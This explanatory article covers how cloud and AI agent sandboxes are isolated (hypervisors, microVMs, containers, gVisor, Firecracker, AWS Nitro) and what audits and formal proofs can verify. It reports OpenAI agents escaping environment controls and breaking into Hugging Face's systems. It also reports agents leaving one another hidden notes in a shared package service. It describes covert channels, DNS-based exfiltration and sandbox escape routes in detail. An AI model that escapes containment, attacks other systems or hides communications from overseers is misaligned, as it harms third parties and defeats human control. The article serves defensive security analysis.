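# Isolation in shared clouds and AI agent sandboxes, and what audits can verify

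## What it means to say that a hosted environment is isolated

In cloud computing, customers rent processors, memory, storage and networks from a provider and use them over the internet or a private network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists resource pooling as one of its essential characteristics. The provider serves many customers from the same equipment and reassigns it as demand changes, and customers generally neither control nor know exactly where their software runs. One company's payroll program may therefore share a processor with another customer's website.

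Developers of AI agents use the same arrangement. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as computer commands, and other software carries them out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud environment, with its own copy of the files and network restrictions, so that one run cannot contaminate another.

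A hosted environment is isolated if what happens inside it does not affect other customers or the provider's own systems. Cloud providers and AI developers both promise this isolation, but it can fail. According to OpenAI, agents it was testing in July 2026 got past the controls on their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The parts of a shared machine

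The kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full control of the processor, memory and disks, and every other program must go through it to use them. A hypervisor is privileged software that divides one physical machine's processor and memory among several virtual machines, each of which has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. The physical machine and the software that runs it are called the host, and the virtual machines are called guests. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018) describes the hypervisor's main job as keeping guests apart while controlling how they share the hardware, much as an operating system does for programs.

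A guest also needs disks and a network card. A host program called the virtual machine monitor (VMM) sets up the guest and imitates these devices for it. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few imitated devices, so it starts quickly. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the system and use the host's kernel instead of a separate one. NIST (2017) classifies containers as a form of operating-system virtualization. "Sandbox" is the loosest term, covering any environment meant to confine untrusted code, whether the technique is a microVM, a container or a set of permissions.

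A tenant is a customer, or one agent's task, whose software shares machines with other tenants' software and should not be able to affect it. Two tenants may belong to the same company, as when a developer runs a thousand agent tasks side by side. The provider manages all the tenants' environments through systems called the control plane. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, which describes the servers that Amazon Web Services rents out, distinguishes the machines that run customers' software (the data plane) from the services that create, change and delete customers' environments (the control plane).

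Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program. The control plane picks a server and instructs its host software to start a microVM. The VMM gives the microVM some memory, a virtual network card and a virtual disk that holds a copy of the developer's code. The agent's commands run inside the microVM. When the agent writes a file, `setup.sh`, the guest's kernel sends the bytes to the virtual disk, and the VMM stores them on a physical disk or passes them to a storage service elsewhere in the building. When the agent installs a software package, the request goes through the virtual network card to a package server that the provider runs for all of its sandboxes. Throughout, another customer's microVM is running on the same processor. When the agent finishes, the control plane returns the changed files to the developer and deletes the microVM.

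### Two boundaries

In that picture, `setup.sh` could wrongly end up in either the other customer's microVM or the provider's own systems.

Government guidance treats isolation between customers separately from isolation between customers and the provider. CESG's *Summary of Cloud Security Principles*, written for the British public sector, calls for separation between customers so that a malicious or compromised one cannot affect the service or data of another. The public cloud chapter of the security manual from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) applies to services that strictly isolate customers' environments from each other and from the provider's management systems. These are conditions that a service has to meet, not findings about any particular provider.

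The boundaries differ in how much harm a failure can do. A tenant that reads a neighbour's memory harms that one neighbour, while a tenant that takes over the control plane may be able to create, copy or delete the environments of every customer it serves. One breach can also lead to others. Chandramouli warns that a guest that takes control of the hypervisor can go on to attack the other guests on that host. How far the damage spreads beyond the host depends on the design. AWS, for instance, gives its hypervisor no networking software and no access to the internal network, so an intruder there would still have to cross another boundary to get beyond the host.

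### A claim about files

A provider or an AI developer might claim of a hosted environment that "files in this environment cannot reach any other system."

A file is a string of stored bytes that does nothing until a program reads, copies or runs it. `setup.sh` may contain a command that deletes a disk, yet it can sit in storage for years without doing harm. The claim that an environment is isolated is therefore about every way something outside it could read, copy or run a file inside it, or learn what the file contains.

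Some of these routes open only after the agent has finished. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists files that other programs read automatically. For example, a command window runs the startup file `~/.zshrc` when it opens. Settings for Git, a tool that programmers use to share code, can redirect sensitive data to an attacker's address. Coding tools also support hooks, which are commands triggered automatically by an event, and NVIDIA points out that a poisoned hook in a shared code repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. The sandbox may have worked perfectly while the agent ran, but the harm occurs later, when a program uses one of these files on a developer's own computer with the developer's permissions.

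*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that sandboxing is effective only if all relevant effects are mediated, meaning that each one must pass through a check. Taken literally, the example claim is false of almost any useful sandbox, because the developer wants the repaired program back. A defensible version would be that files leave only by routes the operator has declared and that each of these routes has a check, but confirming this requires finding every route out of the sandbox.

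### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) illustrates the difficulty with a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing anything to the program's owner. In the agent's case, the untrusted program is whatever the agent runs, and the private data are the files.

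His list of leaks begins with obvious ones. The program can save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy.

A subtler leak uses file locks. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A confined program with only read permission can use this rule to send bits to an accomplice outside without putting data in any file. It holds a file open for "true" and closes it for "false", and the accomplice learns the value by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson's scheme needs three files. One carries the bit, the sender uses another to show that a bit is ready, and the receiver uses the third to confirm that it has read the bit. Both then reset their signals and start again.

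In the last leak on the list, the program sends data without a file by varying how much it computes and how much it uses the disk. An accomplice on the same machine detects the signal by watching its own work speed up and slow down. Lampson observed that suitable coding can get a message through this noisy channel as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low. He called such channels covert because nobody designed them to carry information. A covert channel involves two cooperating parties, whereas a side channel lets one party infer another's data, from timing or other effects of shared hardware, without the other's help.

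Lampson's simplest rule, that a confined program must call no other program, would stop every leak, but he called it impractical because even a request to read from a disk is a call on the supervisor, roughly what is now the kernel or hypervisor. His workable alternative lets the program call the supervisor if the customer trusts it, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. The supervisor's designers must then list every possible channel and block each one. Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, he suggested slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity to hide its pattern, or, with less overhead, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. A designer who accepts some leakage can claim only that little information gets out.

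### Seven component claims

The example claim breaks down into seven narrower claims, each about a different group of routes. It is true only if all seven are true.

- *Memory and processor state*: no other tenant can read or alter the environment's memory, or the values that the processor holds while running it. Chandramouli gives the case of a hypervisor with faulty memory management, which discloses one guest's memory to another.
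- *Host software*: nothing that the environment sends to the hypervisor, the VMM or the host's kernel can take control of them. The claim fails if a malformed request to an imitated disk makes the VMM run the guest's commands on the host.
- *Storage and exported files*: stored files remain unreadable to others, and files that leave by a declared route cause nothing unintended where they arrive. It fails if a developer copies a repaired program home and a hook that the agent planted runs on the developer's computer.
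- *Network*: traffic leaving the environment, known as egress, goes only to permitted destinations. It fails if a program spells out a file's contents in a series of requests to look up internet names, which the filter lets through.
- *Shared services and credentials*: services that several environments use do not carry files between them, and passwords or access tokens inside an environment open nothing beyond its task. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents left notes for one another as files in a shared package service, using credentials that OpenAI had given them.
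- *Shared-hardware timing*: no other tenant can learn about the files from the speed of hardware that both use. It fails if a neighbour times its own memory accesses and works out part of an encryption key.
- *The provider's own access*: the provider's staff and management systems cannot read or copy the files outside declared procedures. It fails if an administrator copies a customer's disk.

Evidence for one component claim does not support the others. A hypervisor could keep every page of memory separate, and the file could still leave over the network. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers that separates the boundary with the host from the boundary with the network. The network boundary is meant to stop the agent from sending data out or attacking other systems. The OpenAI example is perhaps more instructive, because the agents that left those notes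 did not need to exploit any flaw. The service accepted files from anyone with the credential, and every agent had it.

The seven also leave out a threat to hypervisors that Chandramouli lists, in which one guest uses so much of the host's capacity that other guests stop working. That would breach the British principle, which protects a customer's service as well as its data, but it would not make the claim about files false.

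### Isolated against whom

An isolation claim means little unless it specifies an attacker, because a barrier that stops one attacker may not stop a more capable one. Four kinds of attacker matter here.

A careless program may delete the wrong folder or send data to the wrong address without trying to escape its environment. AI agents also make such mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Ordinary permissions stop many such mistakes because the program does not try to bypass them.

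A malicious tenant is a paying customer who may run any software, including a kernel written for the attack. Chandramouli therefore treats everything inside a guest as untrusted. He trusts the hardware, the part of the hypervisor that separates guests, and, if the hypervisor runs on top of an ordinary operating system, that system too. These make up the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

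A capable AI agent can have the same powers as a malicious tenant even when no one intended an attack. Hostile instructions hidden in a web page or code repository may redirect it, or it may treat the boundary as an obstacle to finishing its task. *SideKernel* does not distinguish between these causes and assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Rashidi explains why neither a well-behaved model nor a boundary can substitute for the other. Even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if its environment permits it, while a model under an attacker's influence cannot carry out an action that the system refuses.

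Chandramouli's assumptions do not hold when the operator is dishonest, because such an operator controls the host itself, including the parts that Chandramouli trusts. *Airlock* (2026) describes a sandbox designed for this harder case. Its threat model allows the host's operating system, hypervisor and VMM to be malicious and even to collude with the agent. *Sandlock* (2026), by contrast, describes a sandbox for a developer's own machine. Its threat model assumes that the host's kernel is trustworthy and places kernel flaws and side channels out of scope. Both choices are reasonable for their setting, and both sandboxes could truthfully be called "isolated". But if an agent escaped from Sandlock through a kernel flaw, that would not contradict anything Sandlock's designers claimed.

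### "No breach is known"

Providers often support an isolation claim with their track record. AWS cites its "excellent" record of workload isolation as one reason for customers to trust it with sensitive work. A long record under constant attack is evidence, but it includes only the breaches that somebody noticed. As Lampson pointed out in 1973, a customer has proof when a program computes the wrong answer, but a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it.

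The US National Security Agency's *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020) lists shared tenancy as one of four classes that cover most known cloud vulnerabilities. As quoted in Agile IT's *NSA Guidance on Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities*, the agency knew of "no reported isolation compromises in any major cloud platform", although researchers had already shown that such attacks were possible. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, later published by the security company Wiz, describes several flaws that Wiz and other researchers had found within a year and a half. According to Wiz, each could have exposed the data of any customer of the affected service. The vendors dealt with the flaws after researchers reported them, but until then a provider with such a flaw could have truthfully said that it knew of no breach.

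A record also doesn't show whether the protection was switched on. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a threat model and taxonomy, holds that a containment claim requires a record that the relevant control was active during execution. For the network claim, that would mean evidence that the egress filter was running with the intended rules while the agent was working. The paper lists misconfiguration and undiscovered kernel and hypervisor flaws as risks that remain even with such records.

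## How hypervisors, microVMs and containers hold the boundary

A record that a control was active is useful only to someone who knows what the control does. In a virtual machine, the most important controls for the component claims about memory and host software are in the processor.

### Privilege modes and exits

A processor's current mode limits what instructions can do. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they can calculate and use their own memory but cannot operate devices or change the processor's settings. The kernel runs in kernel mode, which allows both. When a program needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file, it makes a system call. A special instruction switches the processor to kernel mode and starts the kernel's code at a fixed entry point, so the program cannot choose where in the kernel execution starts.

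A guest's kernel is also designed to run in kernel mode, but it must not control the real machine. Processors with hardware virtualization, such as Intel chips with VT-x, therefore distinguish between running a guest and running the host. A guest has its own user mode and kernel mode, and the hypervisor runs outside both, so an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has no privileges on the host.

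Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor at full speed. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* gives the example of adding two numbers, which needs no help from the hypervisor. If an instruction would do something sensitive, such as change a register that controls the processor, the processor suspends the guest and switches to the hypervisor. This switch is called an exit. The hypervisor works out a permitted result, puts it where the guest will read it, and resumes the guest as if the instruction had run normally.

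Linux hosts divide this work between KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs guests, and the VMM, an ordinary program. *I/O in Linux Hypervisors and Virtual Machines* (2025), a set of university slides, shows KVM paired with QEMU, a long-established VMM. Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* describes an exit in Firecracker, the VMM that AWS wrote for its microVMs. The guest writes to what looks like a register on its network card. The processor pauses the guest, Firecracker collects the outgoing data, and the guest resumes.

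Many exits pass guest-controlled values to privileged host code, so the host-software claim depends on that code handling every such value safely.

### Two guests, one address

The processor itself checks a guest's memory reads and writes, using tables that software has prepared. These accesses are so frequent that an exit for each one would be far too slow.

Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A program refers to its data by virtual addresses, and the kernel's page table matches each virtual page to a physical one. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel's "physical" memory is itself virtual, so the processor translates each address in two stages. The first stage uses the guest kernel's page table, which the guest can edit freely. The second stage maps the result to the machine's real memory, using a table that only the hypervisor can edit.

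Suppose guests A and B share a server, and a program in each reads address 49,352. This is byte 200 of virtual page 12, since 12 × 4,096 + 200 = 49,352. Both guests' kernels happen to map virtual page 12 to guest page 5.

| Stage | Guest A | Guest B |
|---|---|---|
| Address the program uses | 49,352 (page 12, byte 200) | 49,352 (page 12, byte 200) |
| After the guest kernel's table | 20,680 (page 5, byte 200) | 20,680 (page 5, byte 200) |
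| After the hypervisor's table | 3,686,600 (page 900, byte 200) | 5,488,840 (page 1,340, byte 200) |

Machine page 900 holds part of `setup.sh`. Guest B can rewrite its own page table to point page 12 at any guest page, but it cannot reach page 900 because the hypervisor's table for B has no entry that maps to it. If B tries to access a guest page that has no entry in that table, the processor exits to the hypervisor, which can supply a fresh page or stop the guest.

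Now suppose one entry in the hypervisor's table for B is wrong and sends guest page 5 to machine page 900. B's program reads address 49,352 and receives a byte of `setup.sh`. The processor found a valid entry and used it, so no exit occurs and no error message appears. B can also read the other 4,095 bytes of the page, and if the entry permits writing, B can change the script before A runs it. Some entries cover large pages of 2 MiB, so one wrong entry there exposes 512 times as much. The worst case is an entry that leads to the hypervisor's own tables and permits writing, because B could then give itself access to every page on the machine.

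Correct tables alone are not quite enough to isolate memory, because processors keep a small cache of recent translations to save time. If the hypervisor takes page 900 from A and gives it to B without clearing the old translation, A may be able to read B's data for a while. Memory isolation therefore depends on the code that edits the tables, the order of its steps, and the processor.

### Imitated devices and the IOMMU

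A guest typically uses a virtual disk through a queue in its own memory. It writes a request to the queue, such as "copy block 7,000 of the disk to guest page 5", and signals the VMM, which copies the data. The VMM has to check both the block number and the page number. If two customers' disks are adjacent parts of one physical disk, an unchecked block number could return another customer's data.

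Every emulated device adds code that handles requests from the virtual machine. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues count more than 40 such devices in QEMU, including video and audio. Firecracker, which they built at AWS, has only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The disk takes about 1,400 lines of code and the keyboard controller fewer than 50.

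A physical network card or disk controller can read and write memory without going through the processor, so the processor's tables do not limit what it can access. This does no harm while only the host's software controls the device. But some designs give a guest direct use of the device for speed, and a malicious guest could then use it to copy any part of the machine's memory.

An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) blocks this route. It sits between the devices and memory, and translates the address in each device's request using a table the hypervisor set up for that device. In the example, a network card assigned to guest B could reach page 1,340, but the IOMMU would reject a request for page 900. A wrong entry in the device's table does the same damage as one in the hypervisor's table for the guest.

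### Containers

Containers rely on the host's kernel to keep them apart, rather than on exits and the second stage of translation. Their programs make system calls directly to that same kernel. In Linux, namespaces give each container its own view of processes, files and network connections, and control groups limit its use of the processor and memory. A filter called seccomp blocks system calls that the container should not need. Agache and colleagues consider seccomp the most important security boundary among these features.

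The filter still has to allow many system calls. Agache and colleagues cite research finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needed 224 different system calls to run without problems. An operator who blocks more of them makes the kernel harder to attack but breaks the programs that need them. This loss of compatibility is the main documented drawback of a well-protected container, since containers otherwise add very little overhead.

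A container's trusted computing base includes the host's entire kernel. According to the security introduction for gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, filters and namespaces reduce what an untrusted program can attack, but the kernel that enforces them is the same one the program can call. AWS took this into account when it first built Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs on demand. It used containers only to separate programs belonging to the same customer, and gave different customers different virtual machines.

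### gVisor

gVisor runs ordinary containers but puts a second kernel between them and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, is a program that reimplements a large part of Linux. When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts the call and handles it. For real resources, such as memory or a network connection, the Sentry makes system calls of its own to the host. In the project's words, gVisor "implements Linux by way of Linux".

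gVisor's *Security Model* adds that the Sentry itself can use only a reduced set of the host's system calls. An attacker who finds a flaw in the Sentry therefore controls a process that Linux still confines, and would usually need a second flaw to escape. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls this a two-layer sandbox. The trusted computing base consists of the Sentry, the helper process that supplies its files, and the host's kernel, although the untrusted program can call only the first of these directly.

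Compatibility is again a problem. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), published by gVisor's developers in April 2026, demonstrates three AI agents running on one machine. Perot and Chen had to replace the names of services in a standard web-crawling package with fixed network addresses, because gVisor's network software was incompatible with the usual way of looking up names. They also describe gVisor as relatively difficult to build into existing applications. But they report that its sandboxes start and stop in milliseconds and that a machine can hold more of them than virtual machines.

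### Firecracker

Code in a Firecracker microVM makes system calls to its own guest kernel. That kernel can offer all of Linux's features because the design already treats it as untrusted. On the host, the guest can reach KVM, through VM exits, and the few devices that Firecracker emulates.

Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. KVM adds another 120,000. But they acknowledge that Firecracker's trusted computing base is larger than those figures suggest, because it relies on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory management and much of the handling of disk and network data. A guest cannot make system calls to that kernel, but a bug in its memory management could still give one guest's memory page to another.

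An attacker who took control of Firecracker would still be inside a second sandbox. A program called the jailer starts each Firecracker process with an almost empty file system, no view of other processes, and a seccomp filter that allowed 24 system calls in 2020.

The same paper reports Firecracker's overhead. Each microVM needed about 3 MB of memory on top of the guest's own, against roughly 131 MB with QEMU, and could start running a customer's code in under 125 milliseconds. Disk access was much slower than on the bare machine. The hardware could handle over 340,000 small reads a second, but a Firecracker guest managed only about 13,000 because Firecracker processed them one at a time. Network speed was about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to fix the disk problem, so these 2020 results may not describe today's version. To prevent some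 timing leaks, AWS also turned off hyperthreading on its Firecracker servers, so each processor core ran only one stream of instructions at a time.

### The AWS Nitro System

Hypervisors generally rely on an ordinary operating system to run devices and management software. On AWS's early servers this was a privileged Linux virtual machine called dom0. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* describes how the company replaced dom0 piece by piece, until the C5 servers of 2017 no longer needed it.

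Nitro Cards now do the work of dom0. They are small computers with their own processors and software, installed in the same server. A standard called SR-IOV lets one card present itself as many devices, and the hypervisor assigns some of these to each guest. The guest then exchanges data with the card directly, which generally requires an IOMMU. The hypervisor runs on the main processor, where it mainly divides up memory and processor cores and assigns devices. *Nitro Enclaves*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as based on KVM. AWS built the hypervisor without device drivers, general-purpose file systems or any way to type commands into it.

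Untrusted code can therefore interact with the hypervisor, through exits, and with the devices that the cards provide to its guest. Both belong to the trusted computing base. Customers still have to trust device software after it moves from the shared processor to a card, because the cards carry all their network traffic and hold the keys to their encrypted disks. The advantage of the move is that the boundary between the hypervisor and AWS's internal network now runs between two separate computers. On servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors, customers have to trust even less of the software on the main processor. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that a small component inside the hypervisor is the only software that can give access to guests' memory, registers and devices, and that AWS has mathematically proved some of its properties.

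Nitro is also meant to restrict the provider's own access. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the servers, read a guest's memory or read its encrypted disks. It says maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. *Security benefits of the Nitro architecture*, by the consultancy Xebia, adds that remote login is disabled on Nitro components that run an operating system. But AWS writes and signs the software that enforces these rules, and can replace it while customers' guests are running. An insider who could get altered software signed and installed would not need to log in to reach customers' data, so the claim also depends on how AWS controls its updates.

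The main drawbacks of this design are the hardware it requires and the capacity it leaves unused. AWS had to reimplement every component of its virtualization system, partly in custom chips. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that a standard guest keeps its processor cores and memory for as long as it stays on the server, so AWS cannot sell a core to someone else while the guest is idle. Guests of a cheaper type take turns on the same cores. In 2020, by contrast, AWS promised the Lambda guests on a machine up to ten times its resources in total, expecting most of them to be idle at any moment. Agache and colleagues also noted that hardware could not yet give thousands of short-lived virtual machines direct access to devices, which is one reason Firecracker emulates its devices.

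Lambda uses both designs. Its Firecracker microVMs run on "bare metal" servers, which AWS provides without the Nitro Hypervisor. Firecracker, KVM and Linux keep Lambda's customers apart, so two AWS customers may depend on different software for the same promised isolation. The Nitro Cards sit between the whole server and AWS's network, and a separate security chip stops software on the main processor from altering the server's firmware. Without the chip, a hypervisor would have to do this.

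### Where the files are stored

Page tables protect `setup.sh` only while it is in memory. In storage, its protection depends on how the host separates disks, folders and old copies.

A virtual disk is a numbered series of blocks. The guest's kernel organizes the blocks into files and folders, and the host only has to read and write blocks by number. Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over direct access to the host's folders for security reasons. File systems are large and complex, and a host that handles only blocks does not expose its file system code to the guest. Isolation then depends on the control plane connecting each guest to the right stored disk. If it connects a guest to another customer's disk, the guest's kernel can open the files on it as usual. Firecracker's jailer reduces this risk on the host by giving each Firecracker process access only to its own guest's disk image.

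On Nitro servers, disk encryption keys are unencrypted only in the Nitro cards' memory, where neither customers' code nor AWS's staff can read them. Someone who stole a physical disk would get unreadable data. But if the control plane attached a disk to the wrong guest and also supplied its key, the card would decrypt the files for that guest.

With a shared folder, the guest asks for a file by name and the host opens it. The host must make sure that no name or link in the folder leads to a file outside it. Sharing can also weaken memory isolation. gVisor's *Resource Model* explains that sandboxes opening the same host file may share physical memory, which leaves side channels possible. Agache and colleagues recommend against sharing files between microVMs for the same reason.

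In Perot and Chen's demonstration, two sandboxes deliberately share a folder. One sandbox contains the agent, and the other contains Docker, a program that starts containers. The folder holds a socket, a special file that programs use to exchange messages, and the agent sends Docker commands through it. Even if gVisor confined both sandboxes perfectly, the agent would still control the containers in the second one. Anyone checking the example claim would need to count that socket as a route out of the agent's sandbox.

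A snapshot is a saved copy of a guest's disk, and often its memory, from which the operator can restart that guest or start many others. If a snapshot captures a password in an agent's memory, every guest started from it has the password too. Deleting the original microVM does not delete the snapshot, so the storage claim has to cover every saved copy and everyone who can restore one. AWS's *Confidential computing* describes dedicated software that handles snapshots and hibernation and encrypts the memory so that AWS's own operators cannot read it.

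The host must also wipe memory before giving it to another guest. Suppose guest A ends and the host gives machine page 900 to guest B. The new table entry is correct, but B can read A's data unless the host has overwritten the page. Linux normally zeroes memory before giving it to a new process, and a VMM that runs as a Linux process benefits from this. When guests take turns on a core, the processor's internal state needs clearing too. According to AWS's account of side channels, the Nitro Hypervisor removes all state from the previous guest before another runs on the same core. The account also mentions that physical pages may be reused on the cheaper type of guest, but it does not describe how the hypervisor wipes them.

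A service that wipes microVMs between customers may not wipe them between tasks. Lambda uses each microVM for only one customer's program, but may run that program in it many times for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that keeps rising from one run to the next. Reuse saves time for an ordinary program, but an agent service that reused a microVM this way could carry `setup.sh` from one task into the next. That would be a failure of isolation if each task counts as a separate tenant.

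### What agent sandboxes use

An agent sandbox combines these parts much as Lambda does. On each Lambda server, a management program keeps a few microVMs already started. It passes each request over a network connection to a small program inside a microVM, which replies the same way. Agache and colleagues single out this exchange as important for security because the management program serves many customers and the microVM serves only one. An agent service needs a similar connection to send commands and collect results. Perot and Chen recommend keeping passwords and the software that decides what the agent may do outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter them.

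OpenAI has said publicly that it uses microVMs. In a July 2026 talk reported by The Stack, a technology news site, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, rejected containers because a single successful attack on the shared kernel could expose the host. He argued that gVisor makes a direct attack harder, but that an attacker could compromise gVisor first and then the host. With a microVM, an agent that takes over its guest kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the VMM or an emulated device. Bhardwaj said this makes escape substantially harder, but not impossible.

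His comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because escaping from a microVM can also take two steps if the VMM runs in its own jail. A clearer difference is that the processor enforces the microVM's first barrier. OpenAI's agents got out that month through a flaw in an internal software package service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use, so the design of the sandboxes was apparently not what failed. A warning in gVisor's security model fits this case: an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if it can exploit a service over the network.

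The provider Northflank uses gVisor for some workloads and microVMs for those that need a hardware-enforced boundary, according to its article *What is gVisor*. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five products on their own server, each in its default configuration. They ran the same short Python data-analysis task 100 times in each product and counted the different system calls that reached the host's kernel.

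| Product | Isolation software | Kernel inside the sandbox | System calls the host filter allows | Different calls observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | Its own | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, number unknown | 8 |
| E2B | Firecracker (microVM) | Its own | 55 | 13 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | Its own | No filter | 25 |
| gVisor | gVisor | The Sentry | 84 | 41 |
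| Daytona | runc (container) | The host's | No filter | 62 |

The last column broadly supports Bhardwaj's ranking, because the task used fewer kinds of host system call in the microVMs than in gVisor or the container. It measures how much of the host's kernel was used, not how many flaws an attacker could find there. The filter column shows that products with the same basic design can differ considerably. microsandbox had no filter around its VMM, so it lacked the second barrier that Firecracker's design provides. Daytona ran a container without the filter that Agache and colleagues consider the most important part of container security. Arrakis used the fewest calls, but it gave programs inside the guest access to KVM's interface, which lets them create their own virtual machines and exposes more complicated code to attack.

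Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume one operator running untrusted code on its own machines, and they exclude attacks by one customer on another. A provider could use their results to support the host-software claim for the versions they tested, but not to show that its customers are safe from each other's timing attacks or that its control plane is secure.

### What a design document can establish

A good design document lists the communication routes that are supposed to exist, because nobody can check a route they don't know about. AWS's security paper of 15 February 2024 is unusually specific about these routes. In the design described in its section *Passive communications design*, the control plane sends commands to the main Nitro Card, which sends commands to the hypervisor. The hypervisor never initiates communication with the card, and the card never initiates communication with the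 control plane. Even usage statistics leave the server only when the control plane requests them.

An outsider can use such a description to work out what would count as a failure. AWS treats any attempt by the main card to open an outgoing connection on the control plane's network as a sign of a fault or an intrusion, and an auditor could test whether such an attempt raises an alarm. The description also reveals less obvious routes out of the guest. The cards give each guest a serial port for troubleshooting, and AWS lets customers read what the guest prints there. A program that printed `setup.sh` to this port would send the file out of the guest without using the network or a disk, so a customer who had blocked all network traffic might still overlook it.

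The running system may not match the document that describes it. A design can require a second-stage table that keeps two guests apart, but the wrong entry in the earlier example would be a fault in the running software or its data, which no description of the design would reveal. Some protections also depend on whoever installs the software. Firecracker's developers publish recommended settings for production servers, including turning off hyperthreading, and acknowledge that operators in less demanding environments may choose to skip some of them. A customer who knows only that a provider uses Firecracker therefore doesn't know which of these settings the provider has applied.

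Providers face the same difficulty with their own machines. Agache and colleagues found from experience that software is extremely hard to keep consistent across many servers when staff update them in place. AWS therefore patches Lambda servers by replacing the whole software image on each one, then checks that every server has the patch. The results of those checks would be better evidence about the running system than the design paper, but customers do not normally see them.

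Documents also go out of date. Firecracker's filter allowed 24 system calls in 2020, but 55 in the copy that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested in 2026. The increase may be harmless, but someone relying on the older paper would have the wrong figure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could inspect that copy because they had installed it themselves, but for E2B's own cloud service they recorded the Firecracker version as "opaque".

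## What mathematical proofs show about a hypervisor

Tests may miss a bug, especially one that appears only under an unusual combination of events. Formal verification is stricter because engineers prove mathematically that the code follows a rule for every possible input, such as never giving one guest another guest's memory.

### Specification, implementation and proof

Engineers first write a specification, which states precisely, in logic, what a program may do. Suppose a hypervisor has a function that gives a guest one page of the machine's memory. If the page is free, the specification might require that the guest becomes its owner, that the page contains only zeros and that nothing else on the machine changes. If the page is in use, the function must return an error and change nothing. The engineers then prove that the implementation, the code that runs, refines the specification,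 which means that the specification allows everything the implementation can do.

If the function takes a 64-bit page number, a computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try every value. A proof needs only two cases, free pages and pages in use, because the reasoning in each case does not depend on the particular number.

One standard method works backwards from the desired result. For each operation, the engineers calculate the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees the right result. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of adding x and y, which requires the sum to be small enough to store. If the computer stores the sum in one byte, which holds numbers up to 255, then 200 and 100 fail the condition. The engineers have to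 prove that the program never adds such values.

Proofs about real programs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too many for people to check by hand. Engineers write them with a proof assistant, a program that helps construct a proof and checks every step against the rules of logic. NW Quantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an Amazon article about the proof assistant of that name, explains that only a limited part of a proof assistant's code can create a theorem. A bug elsewhere in the code may prevent someone from finishing a proof, but it should not allow a false statement to be accepted as a theorem.

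Code can match its specification and still be insecure. If the specification above did not require the page to be zeroed, an implementation could refine it and still give guest B a page full of guest A's data. Engineers therefore also prove that the specification itself keeps guests' data apart.

### Noninterference

Confidentiality is usually defined as noninterference, which means that one guest's secrets must have no effect on anything another guest can observe. A rule against copying is not enough, because a guest's data can leak without anyone copying it.

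Let V(s, p) be the part of the machine's state s that guest p can observe, such as its own memory and registers. Two states s and t look the same to p if V(s, p) = V(t, p). Let s′ and t′ be the states after the machine's next step. Noninterference requires that, for every guest p and every possible step:

if V(s, p) = V(t, p), then V(s′, p) = V(t′, p).

Each step then starts from two states that still look the same to p, so the result holds for runs of any length. Two runs that differ only in guest A's secrets look the same to every other guest.

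Suppose guest A's secret is a single byte, either 0 or 1. Guest B can read its own memory and a status value that the hypervisor sets.

| What the hypervisor does | What B reads if A's byte is 0 | What B reads if A's byte is 1 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives B a free page filled with zeros | 0 | 0 | Holds |
| Gives B the page that A has just released, without wiping it | 0 | 1 | Fails |
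| Sets B's status value to 1 if A's byte is 1, and to 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 | Fails |

In the last row, which resembles an example from Amazon Science, B obtains the secret even though the hypervisor never gives B any of A's memory. Integrity requires the reverse, that nothing other guests do affects A's private data.

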